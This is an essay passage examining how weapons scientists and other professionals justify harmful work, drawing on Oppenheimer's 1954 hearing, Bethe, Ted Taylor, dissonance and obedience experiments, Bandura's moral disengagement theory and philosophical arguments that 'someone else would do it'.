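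In 1954 the commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. One allegation was that he had held back the hydrogen bomb. Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, prints about a quarter of the transcript, including the two passages in which Oppenheimer called a design sweet. The Energy Department has since released the censored parts, but at first glance they don't seem to change much, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*.

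In the first passage, from 13 April, Oppenheimer was answering questions from his own lawyer. He had just said that it wasn't very meaningful to speculate about what the advisers would have done in 1949 with a better technical picture, but he went on to do so. He said that "when you see something that is technically sweet ...", and that the argument about its uses comes after it works. He gave the atomic bomb as an example, saying he didn't think anybody had opposed making it. He couldn't imagine that the tone of the advisers' report would have been the same if they had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951, though he wasn't at all sure that the others would agree.

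Three days later Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, suggested that Oppenheimer's concern about the bomb had grown as the bomb became more feasible. Oppenheimer answered that his feeling about developing it had changed in the opposite direction. He said the 1949 programme was "a tortured thing", so people could argue that the country shouldn't want the bomb even if it could have it. But the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", he said, which left only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb.

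In the transcript, Oppenheimer uses the phrase mainly to defend himself. He was accused of obstructing the programme, and his case was stronger if any scientist would have come round once the design was good. People often quote the phrase as a confession, but he never said that going ahead had been wrong. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has echoed the phrase in explaining his own work.

He presented the defence as a general claim about how scientists behave, but Born, Meitner and Rotblat had already shown that the claim does not hold in general.

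The defence also has a gap, because a better design doesn't answer the advisers' objection from 1949. Oppenheimer had already told the board that the advisers objected because they "did not like the weapon", not because they thought nobody could make it. If a bomb of unlimited power is a danger to humanity, finding out how to build one increases the danger.

Later on 13 April, Oppenheimer gave a better argument, which deserves more attention than his famous phrase. He said that if the advisers had had the technical insight of 1951, they would have concluded that it was almost hopeless to keep the hydrogen bomb out of enemy hands, and should have recommended going ahead at full speed. A mutual promise not to build a weapon is worth more when neither side is likely to succeed in building it, and a workable design is evidence that the other side could. But this argument depends only on the design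 being workable, so a clumsy design that was sure to succeed would have supported the same conclusion as an elegant one. Oppenheimer may have meant little more by "sweet" than that this design would work.

His testimony gives another reason to distrust building first and arguing later. He told Gray that his moral convictions had become strong when he realised that the country would "tend to use any weapon we had". If he was right, the time to argue about the hydrogen bomb was before anyone built it, as it had been with the atomic bomb.

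In 1954 Oppenheimer still thought the world would be safer if both sides could have avoided developing the weapon, so the good design doesn't seem to have convinced him that it was less harmful. But he no longer treated whether to build it as an open question. The commission revoked his clearance, and the advice of 1949 counted against him (Mason, 2024, *Thoughts on the H-Bomb Decision, Oppenheimer's Loyalty/Security Hearing*). The government has since vacated the commission's decision.

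### Hans Bethe changes his reasons

Bethe's refusal to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 is hard to reconcile with the claim that scientists go ahead whenever an idea is attractive enough. When Teller asked him to join the project that October, the technical ideas impressed him, and he was torn. He had long discussions with his wife and also talked to his friends, the physicists Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. He and Weisskopf agreed that even if the United States won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, it would lose the things it was fighting for, and he telephoned Teller to refuse.

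The following April, Bethe made his objection public in *Scientific American*. *In Memoriam* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005) quotes the article, in which he called the moral question the most important one. He agreed that it was better to lose one's life than one's liberty, but thought a war with hydrogen bombs would destroy both.

He began work on the bomb that summer, after the Korean War broke out. He testified that he mainly hoped to prove it couldn't be built, because conclusive proof would have made the United States safer than anything else. The Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes him as wanting to "clinch the argument". This is an odd reason to join a weapons programme, but a coherent one, since neither side needs to race for a bomb that can't exist. However, looking for fatal flaws in a design teaches a physicist much the same things as trying to fix them.

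That reason no longer applied after 1951, but Bethe stayed and spent eight months at Los Alamos in 1952, during preparations for the first full-scale test. He now believed that if hydrogen bombs were possible, the United States should have them first and as soon as possible. He explained in 1982 that once the idea was clear, it was obvious that the Russians could presumably do it too. His interviewer, Martin Sherwin, objected that the Germans had spent more than two years on the atomic bomb and made almost no progress, so clever people don't necessarily have an idea just because they could. The objection is a good one, though it would have been risky to rely on it in 1951.

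Bethe replaced his reason and went on with the work, as Marta did when her company abolished its review board. Unlike her, he was responding to a discovery that bore directly on both his old reason and his new one. He also didn't use the new reason to quiet his conscience. Asked in 1954 what had become of his inner troubles, he said they were still with him: "I still feel that maybe I have done the wrong thing". He didn't think the bomb solved any of the country's problems. He seems to have knowingly acted against some of his convictions, which is different from rationalising.

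Bethe later gave two more reasons for working on the bomb. Garwin and von Hippel quote him as saying that if he didn't, "somebody else would", and that around Los Alamos he "might still be a force for disarmament". An encyclopaedia entry, *Bethe, Hans*, traces the first part of the remark to a source from 1968, so it is weak evidence of his thinking in 1950. He added that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

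Bethe did achieve some of the good he had hoped to do from inside. In the late 1950s he chaired a government panel that produced the first design for a system to verify a nuclear test ban, and he later helped turn Congress against missile defences. He might have had the same influence without working on the hydrogen bomb, although his standing as a weapons expert probably helped. By 1983 he thought the bomb had been unnecessary and nobody should have made it. In 1995, aged 88, he called on scientists in all countries to stop working on nuclear weapons.

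### Ted Taylor and the pleasure of the work

Ted Taylor, a physicist who designed atomic bombs at Los Alamos until 1956, is a clearer case of rationalisation. When he heard about Hiroshima as a young naval trainee, he wrote home that he would never have anything to do with nuclear weapons. Four years later he had failed his preliminary exams for a doctorate at Berkeley and had a baby daughter. He accepted a post at Los Alamos without asking whether it involved weapons, and within weeks he was absorbed in designing them. He told himself that he and his colleagues were keeping the peace by making war unthinkable. He later said he had been highly skilled at rationalising what he wanted to do.

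His mother didn't accept this. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ted Taylor’s Interview*, recorded in 1992, he recalled her asking why he worked on a project whose purpose was to kill as many people as possible. He kept answering that the bombs would lead to the abolition of war. Yet during the Korean War he was drawing circles on maps to see how many Chinese troops a bomb could kill. This went beyond the planning needed to back a deterrent threat, because Taylor was promoting bombs for use in a war already under way. He could hardly do that while believing that they had made war impossible.

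He told the interviewer that his ego had suffered badly when he had to leave graduate school, and that after two months at Los Alamos it "went into orbit". Fermi and other famous physicists wanted to hear his ideas, and he enjoyed a sense of "individual personal power over big events, like global war". Discoveries came all the time, while life and death decisions were "somehow going on in the background".

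Taylor later called his attachment to weapons work an addiction. The word fits the thrill he felt and his return to weapons work after leaving Los Alamos for a project on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but it is less apt in that he hardly wanted to stop for about five years. He came to believe that he had had doubts all along and that the excitement had suppressed them.

Theodore Taylor turned against nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s, after a spell at the Pentagon. He changed his mind once he no longer spent his days designing bombs, which suggests that the work had kept his doubts away. But at the Pentagon he also learned secret details of the Vietnam War and the growth of nuclear arsenals, which might have changed his mind anyway. By the time he gave his account, he was also an antinuclear campaigner (Fox, 2004, *Theodore Taylor, a Designer of A-Bombs Who Turned Against Them*), and he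 may have judged his former self more harshly as a result.

Taylor also thought that designers' enthusiasm did much to create the demand for weapons. He said that the pressure for new bombs in the 1950s came from the laboratories, not the military. By his account, designers would find that they could make something remarkable, then ask what it might be good for, and before long the Air Force would want it. He credited Ulam and Teller, not Truman, with getting the hydrogen bomb going. Oppenheimer's testimony supports part of this. He said that the military had shown no great interest in more powerful weapons before the autumn of 1949. If Taylor was right, designers who said they were only meeting a military need had helped to create it.

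### Observers among the weapons staff

Three researchers studied people in the nuclear weapons world while they were still working in it. Carol Cohn, an American feminist scholar, attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984 and then spent a year among strategists at a university centre for defence studies. She reported in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) that their technical language was fun to speak and made her feel in control. But as she became fluent, she found it harder to express her own objections, because the vocabulary described what happened to weapons and had few words for what happened to people. Her subjects planned for nuclear war and didn't design bombs, so her findings may not apply to weapons laboratories.

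Debra Rosenthal interviewed scientists and engineers at Los Alamos and Sandia, two nuclear weapons laboratories in New Mexico, for her book *At the Heart of the Bomb: The Dangerous Allure of Weapons Work* (1990).

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. Then, MIT News reported, he debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California at a local high school, and was struck by how passionately the man believed that his work was important and honourable. Gusterson moved to Livermore in 1987 and spent several years there, according to Yee's (1998) review of *Nuclear Rites*, the 1996 book that came out of his time there.

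Gusterson found that many of the laboratory's scientists had considered whether their work was moral. According to his publisher, the University of California Press, many were Christians who were deeply convinced that it was, and some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Gusterson described one former Vietnam protester who finished graduate school when physics jobs were scarce. The man decided that any conventional weapons he designed would actually kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. This reasoning led him to a job he needed, but it also ruled out conventional weapons work that he might otherwise have taken, which a mere excuse wouldn't usually do.

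There are good reasons to believe in deterrence. Alfred Nobel could only predict such an effect, but the Livermore scientists had four decades of evidence, since no country had used a nuclear weapon in war after 1945. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that he firmly believed such weapons would end major total wars, though the thought of using them on cities had always bothered him. Even Taylor accepted in 1992 that world-scale war had ended, though he predicted that people would forever debate why. His interviewer, the historian Richard Rhodes, said there were well-documented incidents in which leaders had backed off because of the bomb.

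Many of the staff went further than this evidence allows. In an interview in Guernica, Gusterson said that they were "quite sure the weapons would never be used". He mentioned that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, a critic of nuclear weapons, considered this belief a form of denial. Lifton may have been right about some of them, but calling a belief denial doesn't show it is false. However, forty years without a nuclear war can't show that the chance of one is zero, and deterrence itself works only if the enemy thinks the weapons might be used.

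Part of that confidence may have come from the work. According to a review of his book in MIT Technology Review, Gusterson argued that nuclear tests gave the scientists a sense of mastery, which they carried over to the military and political setting of the bombs. Although a successful test is good evidence that the designers understand their bomb, it doesn't help predict what a president or a general will do in a crisis. The rules also stopped the staff from discussing their work with outsiders, so they had few chances to hear this from anyone else. One wife found out about her husband's project only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

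### How an interesting problem could mislead people

The evidence that intellectual appeal draws people into harmful work is thinner than the phrase "technically sweet" suggests. Bethe liked Teller's ideas in 1949 but refused to join the work until a war began. Taylor took the first good job he was offered. The appeal of the work explains much better why Taylor stayed, and why a quarrelsome group of physicists left Princeton in agreement.

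Absorption in the work might also take up the attention that doubts need. Taylor, who smothered his doubts, is one example, and Feynman, who admitted that he forgot why he had joined the atomic bomb project, is another. Bethe testified that he hadn't paid much attention to moral questions during the Second World War because he had a very hard job to do and wanted to get it done. Someone in this position may have no occasion to think about such questions, and so no bad argument to refute. But absorption doesn't always have this effect, as Bethe worked hard on the hydrogen bomb and kept worrying about it.

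The pleasure of the work might also bias a person's judgement of the harm, so that a designer comes to think a bomb is less dangerous because designing it is such a good problem. The certainty at Livermore could be an example, but good salaries, like-minded colleagues and hiring people who already believed in deterrence could also have produced it. Oppenheimer is evidence against this bias, since he found the design irresistible but still thought the world would be better off without the bomb.

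Testimony can't be used to separate the effect of interest in a problem from the effects of everything else that came with the job. An experimenter could separate them by giving some people an absorbing version of a harmful task and others a dull version, at the same pay and with nobody giving orders, and then asking both groups how harmful the task was. The best-known experiments on harmful conduct did not test this. In the 1960s, for example, Stanley Milgram told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. He varied such things as how close the experimenter stood, but the task was always tedious.

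One of the most prominent studies of creativity and dishonesty is unusable. *Evil Genius?* (2014), by Francesca Gino and Scott Wiltermuth, reported that cheating made people more creative afterwards. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper in 2023, after Harvard had investigated its data. Even with sound data, the paper would not have shown whether an interesting problem makes people overlook harm.

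Cohn's year among the strategists comes closer to the right test, although she was only one person observing herself. She arrived as a critic and wasn't paid to plan a nuclear war, so neither salary nor orders can easily explain why her objections became harder to voice.

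## Psychological explanations, from cognitive dissonance to moral disengagement, 1957 to 2026

Cohn could notice that her objections were getting harder to voice because she already had them when she arrived. Since 1957 psychologists have tried to produce similar changes of mind in the laboratory and explain them. Their theories differ on when the justification appears. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people act first and adjust their beliefs afterwards. Albert Bandura, a Canadian-American psychologist, thought they prepare the excuse in advance so that they can act without a guilty conscience. Others think many people who do harm believed in the cause from the start. The difference matters to an engineer's critics because refuting a reason she thought of afterwards is unlikely to change what she does.

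### Festinger and the one-dollar lie

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's actions. The American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people try to relieve this discomfort, often by changing one of the beliefs. For example, people can come to think better of something they have done and can't undo.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave a rough formula for the strength of the discomfort, or dissonance, a person feels after saying something she doesn't believe. It depends on D / (D + C), where D is everything that clashes with her having said it, weighted by importance, and C is everything that fits with it, such as a reward or a threat. If D is 4, a small reward that makes C equal to 1 gives a fraction of 4/5, or 0.8, while a large reward that makes C equal to 12 gives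 4/16, or 0.25. So the theory predicts, surprisingly, that a smaller reward should leave people believing what they said more, as long as it is big enough to get them to say it.

To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford do an hour of very boring work. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then half an hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter told most of them that his usual assistant couldn't come, and offered them either $1 or $20 (more than $200 in today's money) to tell the next participant, really a student working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards an interviewer who didn't know which group a student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 for extremely dull to +5 for extremely interesting. Students who hadn't lied gave an average rating of −0.45.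 Those who had lied for $20 gave −0.05, which is hardly different, but those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35.

The experimenters left out eleven students, which left only 20 in each group. Five of the eleven were suspicious. Another four, all in the $1 group, refused the money, told the woman the truth or wanted to phone her to explain. The other two, in the $20 group, refused the money. People who resist like this are probably the least likely to change their minds, so leaving them out raises the average of those who remain. These exclusions probably can't explain the whole difference between the groups, but they could have exaggerated it.

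If the result carries over to jobs, a well-paid engineer has less need to believe in her product than a badly paid one. She can say she does it for the money, like the computer science student who wrote that more money meant compromised morals. But the Stanford students were paid once for telling one lie, while an engineer is paid only as long as the work continues. That gives her a lasting reason to want the work to be harmless. Later experiments on self-serving judgement have directly tested the effect of such a wish.

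After Festinger, researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay, on the theory that anyone acting under instructions has an excuse and so feels less dissonance. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this version, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The design came from a 1983 experiment that had reported a very large effect with ten people in each group. Two groups of students wrote arguments for a policy they were likely to oppose, usually a rise in tuition fees. Experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse and told the other to go ahead. A third group wrote about other policies.

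The freedom to refuse made no difference. On a nine-point scale of support for the unpopular policy, students given a choice averaged 2.60 and students instructed to argue for it averaged 2.66. Both groups were a little more favourable than students who had written about something else, who averaged 2.14. In most of the laboratories, which had also asked about the policy some weeks earlier, support had risen by about one point among students who argued for it and by half a point among the rest.

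Arguing for something therefore seems to make people slightly fonder of it, whether or not they chose to argue for it, but the reason is less clear. The students who argued against their own opinions did report feeling more conflicted, as Festinger would have expected. But those who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy, which is odd if they were changing their minds to relieve the conflict. Students who had relieved it may also have remembered less of it, however. Another possibility is that the students simply persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments.

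Defenders of the older view reanalysed the data. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, found that students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they said they had felt free to refuse. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that people with strong opinions may both feel less free while writing and be harder to persuade, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance. Other critics complained that even the students who were instructed to argue for the policy had felt fairly free. Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which the equivalent group had felt even freer, yet the researchers took the results as support for the theory. They think this way of demonstrating dissonance theory is unreliable, but they don't think they have disproved it. They did not vary anyone's pay,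 so their study does not provide a large modern test of the $1 result.

Engineers and scientists often have to argue in writing for their own projects, in grant applications, safety documents and launch plans. The replication suggests that doing so will shift their opinions a little, even if a manager assigned the task. But the average student who had just argued for higher fees still firmly opposed them, so an hour of advocacy is unlikely to turn an opponent of a project into a supporter.

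### Obedience, or belief in a cause

Dissonance theory doesn't explain much about why people agree to do something harmful. One obvious reason is that somebody in authority told them to. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven, including salesmen, labourers and engineers, and told them the study was about how punishment affects learning. Each man had to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time, from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an accountant playing a part, and the shocks weren't real. He pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts, then fell silent. If a man hesitated, the experimenter went through four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

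In Milgram's experiment, 26 of the 40 men went all the way to 450 volts. A group of psychology students had predicted that about 1 in 100 would. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. When Milgram asked them afterwards how painful the last shocks had been, they most often chose the top of the scale.

Milgram later argued that people under authority enter an "agentic state", seeing themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and losing sight of the consequences. This fits badly with the participants' sweating and trembling. Haslam and Reicher (2012) proposed in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* that the men continued because they believed in the experiment's scientific purpose. Milgram ran about 30 versions of the experiment, and the share who went to 450 volts varied from none to nearly all. Haslam and Reicher note that participants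 tended to go along when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice. If they had been blindly obedient, the direct order should have worked at least as well.

The setting also affected obedience. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share who obeyed fell to 48% when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a commercial building, and to 20% when the experimenter had no academic position. Birney and colleagues tested the idea with a milder task, in which people chose insulting words for 30 groups, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family in a park. Participants who thought the study was neuroscience got through 22.8 groups on average before stopping, against 18.1 for those who thought it was social science. The difference appeared again in a second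 experiment but not in a third. Birney and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran the third in late 2020, when the pandemic had raised the standing of social science. That explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

Interviews with Milgram's participants after the experiment only partly support the theory. Of 46 participants, 11 said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important, but more said that they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, argue that these interviews confirm and extend their account, and people who identify with science may well be more willing to trust a scientist. Even so, trusting that somebody else has checked for danger is a different reason from wanting to advance knowledge. For example, an engineer who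 assumes that the legal department has checked a product may have no enthusiasm for it.

Haslam and Reicher also quote a participant who wrote that he was "happy to have been of service". But by then Milgram had explained the experiment and praised him for his contribution to science, so he may have adopted this reason afterwards. His remark is therefore weak evidence of what he was thinking at 300 volts.

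David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's 2026 analysis of 136 session recordings raises another difficulty. According to Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, participants who seemed to obey broke the rules of the study most of the time. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, explains that Milgram judged obedience mainly by whether participants gave the shocks, and paid little attention to whether they followed the rest of the learning procedure. Someone devoted to the science ought to have cared whether the session still worked as an experiment. The participants may just have been too upset to follow the procedure, though that also makes them seem less like willing servants of science.

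The psychologists Laurent Bègue and Kevin Vezirian tried to change people's attitude to science before giving them the chance to do harm. In *Sacrificing Animals in the Name of Scientific Authority* (2021), they asked participants to inject twelve doses of a toxic chemical into a tank holding a 53-centimetre fish, supposedly for research on learning. Labels showed the chance that the fish would die, which rose to 100% at the twelfth dose, and a monitor showed its heartbeat. The fish was a robot, but the participants thought it was real, according to the psychologists' account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

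In the first experiment, with 151 people, 23% refused to start and 55% gave all twelve doses, according to Faunalytics' *Scientific Authority Increases Support For Animal Experimentation*. In the second, half of the 150 participants first wrote what they liked about science and had in common with scientists, while the others wrote what they disliked about science. Those who had written in favour of science gave more doses.

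Because Bègue and Vezirian assigned the writing tasks, this is better evidence than anything Milgram's participants said afterwards. However, everyone wrote about science before doing the task, so praising science may have made people more willing to poison the fish, or criticising it less willing. In the first experiment, people who had given more doses also said they were more satisfied with the experiment. They may have believed in the research from the start, or come to value it after killing a fish for it, as Festinger would have predicted.

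*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists other explanations of Milgram's results, including reluctance to defy an authority openly and the tendency to continue something once started. These could all operate together. But if a cause motivates people better than an order does, a laboratory director who wants willing staff should explain why the work matters. Oppenheimer did this at Robert Wilson's meeting with his argument about the United Nations.

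### Kunda and the need for a plausible case

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of earlier experiments, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and reach it only if they can find a justification that would convince a neutral observer. As they search for one, their wishes influence which memories come to mind, which rules they use to judge the evidence and how hard they look for flaws. They don't notice that they would have come up with different evidence if they had wanted a different answer, so their conclusion seems objective to them.

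In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little. Men, who had nothing to fear from the claim, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the danger as mild. Kunda and her colleagues also found limits to the effect. When they led students to think that being outgoing helped people succeed, the students rated themselves as more outgoing, but the introverts still rated themselves well below the extraverts.

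Weapons makers seem to have faced the same kind of limit. Haber could hardly have told Hahn that chlorine was harmless, but he could say that it would shorten the war, since nobody could yet prove him wrong. Weizsäcker's story at Farm Hall drew on the Germans' real work on a reactor. If Kunda is right, a successful rationalisation will usually contain a good deal of truth, because one with none wouldn't satisfy the person who needs it.

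If Kunda is right, clear facts should limit what people can convince themselves of. After Germany surrendered, nobody at Los Alamos could still believe they were racing Hitler. But this limit applies to beliefs rather than actions, and most of the scientists kept working.

### Bandura's eight mechanisms

Bandura wanted to know how people break their own moral standards without feeling bad. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of notes on his theory, quotes his 2002 account of how conscience normally works. People watch their own conduct, compare it with their standards and "regulate their actions by the consequences they apply to themselves". Because they can anticipate guilt, they can also avoid it by thinking about the act in a way that makes it seem consistent with their standards. Bandura called this *moral disengagement* and listed eight ways people do it. Three change how they see the conduct,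 two change how they see their own part in it, one plays down its effects and two change how they see the victims.

Marta, the programmer who took a well-paid job building a system to locate mobile phones for the police, could use all eight.

| What she sees differently | Mechanism | What she might say |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct | Moral justification | "The police use this to find kidnapped children." |
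| The conduct | Euphemistic labelling | "We provide location insights." |
| The conduct | Advantageous comparison | "Our competitor reads people's messages, and we only see where they are." |
| Her agency | Displacement of responsibility | "The police decide who to look for." |
| Her agency | Diffusion of responsibility | "Forty of us worked on it, and I only did the maps." |
| The effects | Minimising or distorting the harm | "Nobody has shown that a journalist got hurt because of us." |
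| The victims | Dehumanisation | "To me they're just dots on a screen." |
| The victims | Blaming the victim | "If they had something to hide, they should have left their phones at home." |

People often combine several of these mechanisms. Haber used moral justification when he told Hahn that gas would save lives, and advantageous comparison when he said that the French had started it. Displacement and diffusion are easy to confuse, but Marta displaces responsibility when she assigns it to the police and diffuses it when she divides it among forty colleagues. Researchers have studied diffusion separately in experiments on shared responsibility.

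Most of these mechanisms involve giving reasons, which Marta's friends could dispute. *Moral Disengagement* suggests that euphemisms may work without reasoning, by changing what a person notices or how she classifies the act. Its example is an executioner who thinks of his part in the process as "babysitting". The nuclear strategists' vocabulary affected Cohn similarly, though nobody gave her an argument she could refute.

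A label can also change how people see a victim. In The Conversation's *People believe lab animals have less mental capacity than other animals*, researchers report that people credit the same animal with less of a mind when they learn that it is a test subject. The label alone seems to have this effect, even on people who will never have to experiment on the animal.

### Executioners, employees and engineers

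Bandura's best-known test of the theory on people who do serious harm as part of their job was a study of prison executions. In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo compared three groups of staff at prisons in three southern American states: the teams that carried out executions, staff who supported the families of the victims and the condemned prisoners, and guards who took no part. The execution teams were the most inclined to justify the death penalty on moral, social and economic grounds, to deny personal responsibility and to dehumanise the prisoners. The support staff rejected these views most strongly, and the uninvolved guards were in between.

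This is what Bandura would have expected, but there are other explanations. People who already approved of the death penalty may have been more willing to join an execution team, while those who couldn't bear it asked for other duties. Such *sorting* of people into the work they mind least would produce the same differences even if nobody's views changed. The study compared the groups with each other and didn't follow anyone from before they took the job.

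Research on ordinary workplaces covers many more people but much milder harm. A 2022 meta-analysis of studies of moral disengagement at work, by Babatunde Ogunfowora and colleagues in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, found that employees who were readier to disengage also tended to behave worse. Much of this research relies on questionnaires in which people report both their attitudes and their misconduct, so part of the connection may come from some people being franker than others about both.

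*Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons* (2023) applied the theory to *unethical pro-organisational behaviour* among 281 professional engineers. The term means wrongdoing intended to help one's employer, such as hiding a product's faults from customers. Earlier research had suggested that people who identify strongly with their organisation do more of this, and that moral disengagement explains the link. Among these engineers, identifying with the organisation did not by itself predict such behaviour. Moral disengagement was associated with the behaviour, and also with how important being moral was to the engineers' sense of who they were.

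The result slightly weakens the case for blaming loyalty for bad engineering. A loyal engineer might cover up a fault to protect the company, but she might also report it because a scandal would hurt the company more. If both kinds of loyalty are common, their effects could cancel out in the average. With 281 people, the study could also have missed a weak effect. But the result does fit the history, in which equally loyal people made different choices. Franck and Szilard opposed bombing a city without warning, and they were no less loyal to the American side than the colleagues who supported it.

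The study also couldn't measure how people justify work that breaks no rule, which is what most concerns critics of harmful projects. Its questionnaire covered cheating on an employer's behalf, and an engineer who hides a fault usually knows that she is breaking a rule. Most of the people who designed hydrogen bombs or surveillance systems broke no rule and had the approval of their employers, and often of their governments, so the results may be of little use in understanding them.

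### Excuses, true reasons and believers

The theory's questionnaires don't distinguish false excuses from true justifications. On a widely used workplace scale, which Celia Moore and colleagues published in 2012, respondents score higher for moral disengagement if they say people shouldn't be held accountable for questionable things that an authority told them to do. But a technician whose managers lied to her about what a component was for is less to blame than they are. In the prison study, a guard who thought that executions protect the public scored higher whether he had read the research on deterrence or had never thought about the question. Several of Marta's sentences could also be true. The police may use her system to find kidnapped children, and the competitor may read people's messages.

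The scales measure how readily a person accepts many different excuses, without judging any single one. Someone who readily accepts all of them is unlikely to be right every time. This makes the scales useful for research on groups, where high scorers do tend to behave worse. But they don't help Marta's friends, who want to know about one job and one set of reasons, and would still have to find out who the police are tracking.

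Critics also object that the excuse may come after the act. The criminologist Travis Hirschi made this point about a similar theory of juvenile delinquency in *Causes of Delinquency* (1969). A survey that finds more excuses among wrongdoers can't show which came first. If the excuses come second, they may comfort people without causing the harm, in which case removing them wouldn't prevent it.

In 1975 Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson had students give what they thought were electric shocks to groups who made bad decisions. Beforehand, the students overheard an assistant describe the group either as perceptive and understanding or as an animalistic, rotten bunch. They gave much stronger shocks to the groups they had heard insulted, so the dehumanising description came before the harsher treatment and contributed to it. However, the experimenters supplied that description, while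 engineers usually have to find their own excuses or pick them up from colleagues.

Hirschi himself suggested that both sides could be right, because an excuse someone thinks of after one offence may make the next one easier. I find this the most convincing explanation for technical work, where the harm comes from years of small steps. No matter when Ted Taylor first told himself that his bombs would abolish war, he went on to design more of them, and the belief could have made each one easier to justify.

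A harder objection is that some people have no guilt to suppress. Haslam and Reicher weren't writing about Bandura, but their argument applies to his theory. They say that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of millions of Jews to their deaths, knew what he was doing and thought it was right. If so, he had no need to silence his conscience. Most harmful projects are nothing like the Holocaust, but many of them also employ people who sincerely believe in the work.

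Bandura's followers can answer that he lists moral justification as a mechanism of disengagement because a cause can turn killing into a duty. But this makes the theory very hard to refute. If researchers treat guilt as evidence of a working conscience and its absence as evidence of disengagement, they can never conclude that a weapons designer simply disagrees with the critics. *Moral Disengagement* defines its subject more narrowly, as allowing oneself to violate one's *own* standards. To apply that definition, researchers need to know what a person's standards were before she had a reason to change them.

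There is evidence that some people act against their own moral standards when they take part in harmful work. The men in Milgram's obedience experiment sweated and trembled as they pressed the switches, so they had at least some moral objection to what they were doing. Ted Taylor had sworn off nuclear weapons before he designed one, so he had to justify breaking his own standard. A Livermore scientist who had believed in deterrence since school would have had no such standard to break, even if he worked on the same kind of bomb and defended it in the same words.

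## The argument that someone else would do it, 1973 to 2025

One of the most common reasons people give for working on a harmful project is that somebody else would do it anyway. Bandura's eight mechanisms don't include this reason. Hans Bethe gave it for his work on the hydrogen bomb, and Marta could use it if her company abolished its review board. Unlike a euphemism or an insult to the victims, this reason is a claim about what would happen if the person refused. If it is true, the work may do no extra harm. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether that would justify the work. More recently, economists have tested whether people behave worse when others could take their place.

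### George and the keener chemist

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he is opposed to them. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without him, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably speed up the work. The older chemist admits that the other man's zeal alarms him, which is partly why he wants George to take the job.

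Williams thought a utilitarian, who judges acts only by how much happiness they produce, would have to say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably be developed more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong.

George is the opposite of a rationaliser, because he resists an argument for doing what his family needs. Williams stipulated that the older chemist was right about the rival, but a real George would have only that man's opinion to go on, and would be judging it with a family to feed. Williams warned that such examples arbitrarily restrict the choices, and said that this objection might apply to George's case in particular, since a real chemist might find work in a paint factory or a school.

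### Glover's bandits and MacAskill's bankers

Glover (1975), another British philosopher, examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He found it very hard to dispute, especially for anyone who thinks moral decisions should depend mainly on their consequences. But he treated it as one of several arguments about how little a single person's act matters, and set out to separate them.

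In Glover's most famous example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit clearly does harm by stealing one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that nobody notices the loss of one bean. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) pairs the story with Glover's principle of divisibility, under which a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm it helps to cause. By that principle, each bandit does as much harm in the second raid as in the first, because a bean from each of a hundred bowls adds up to one person's lunch.

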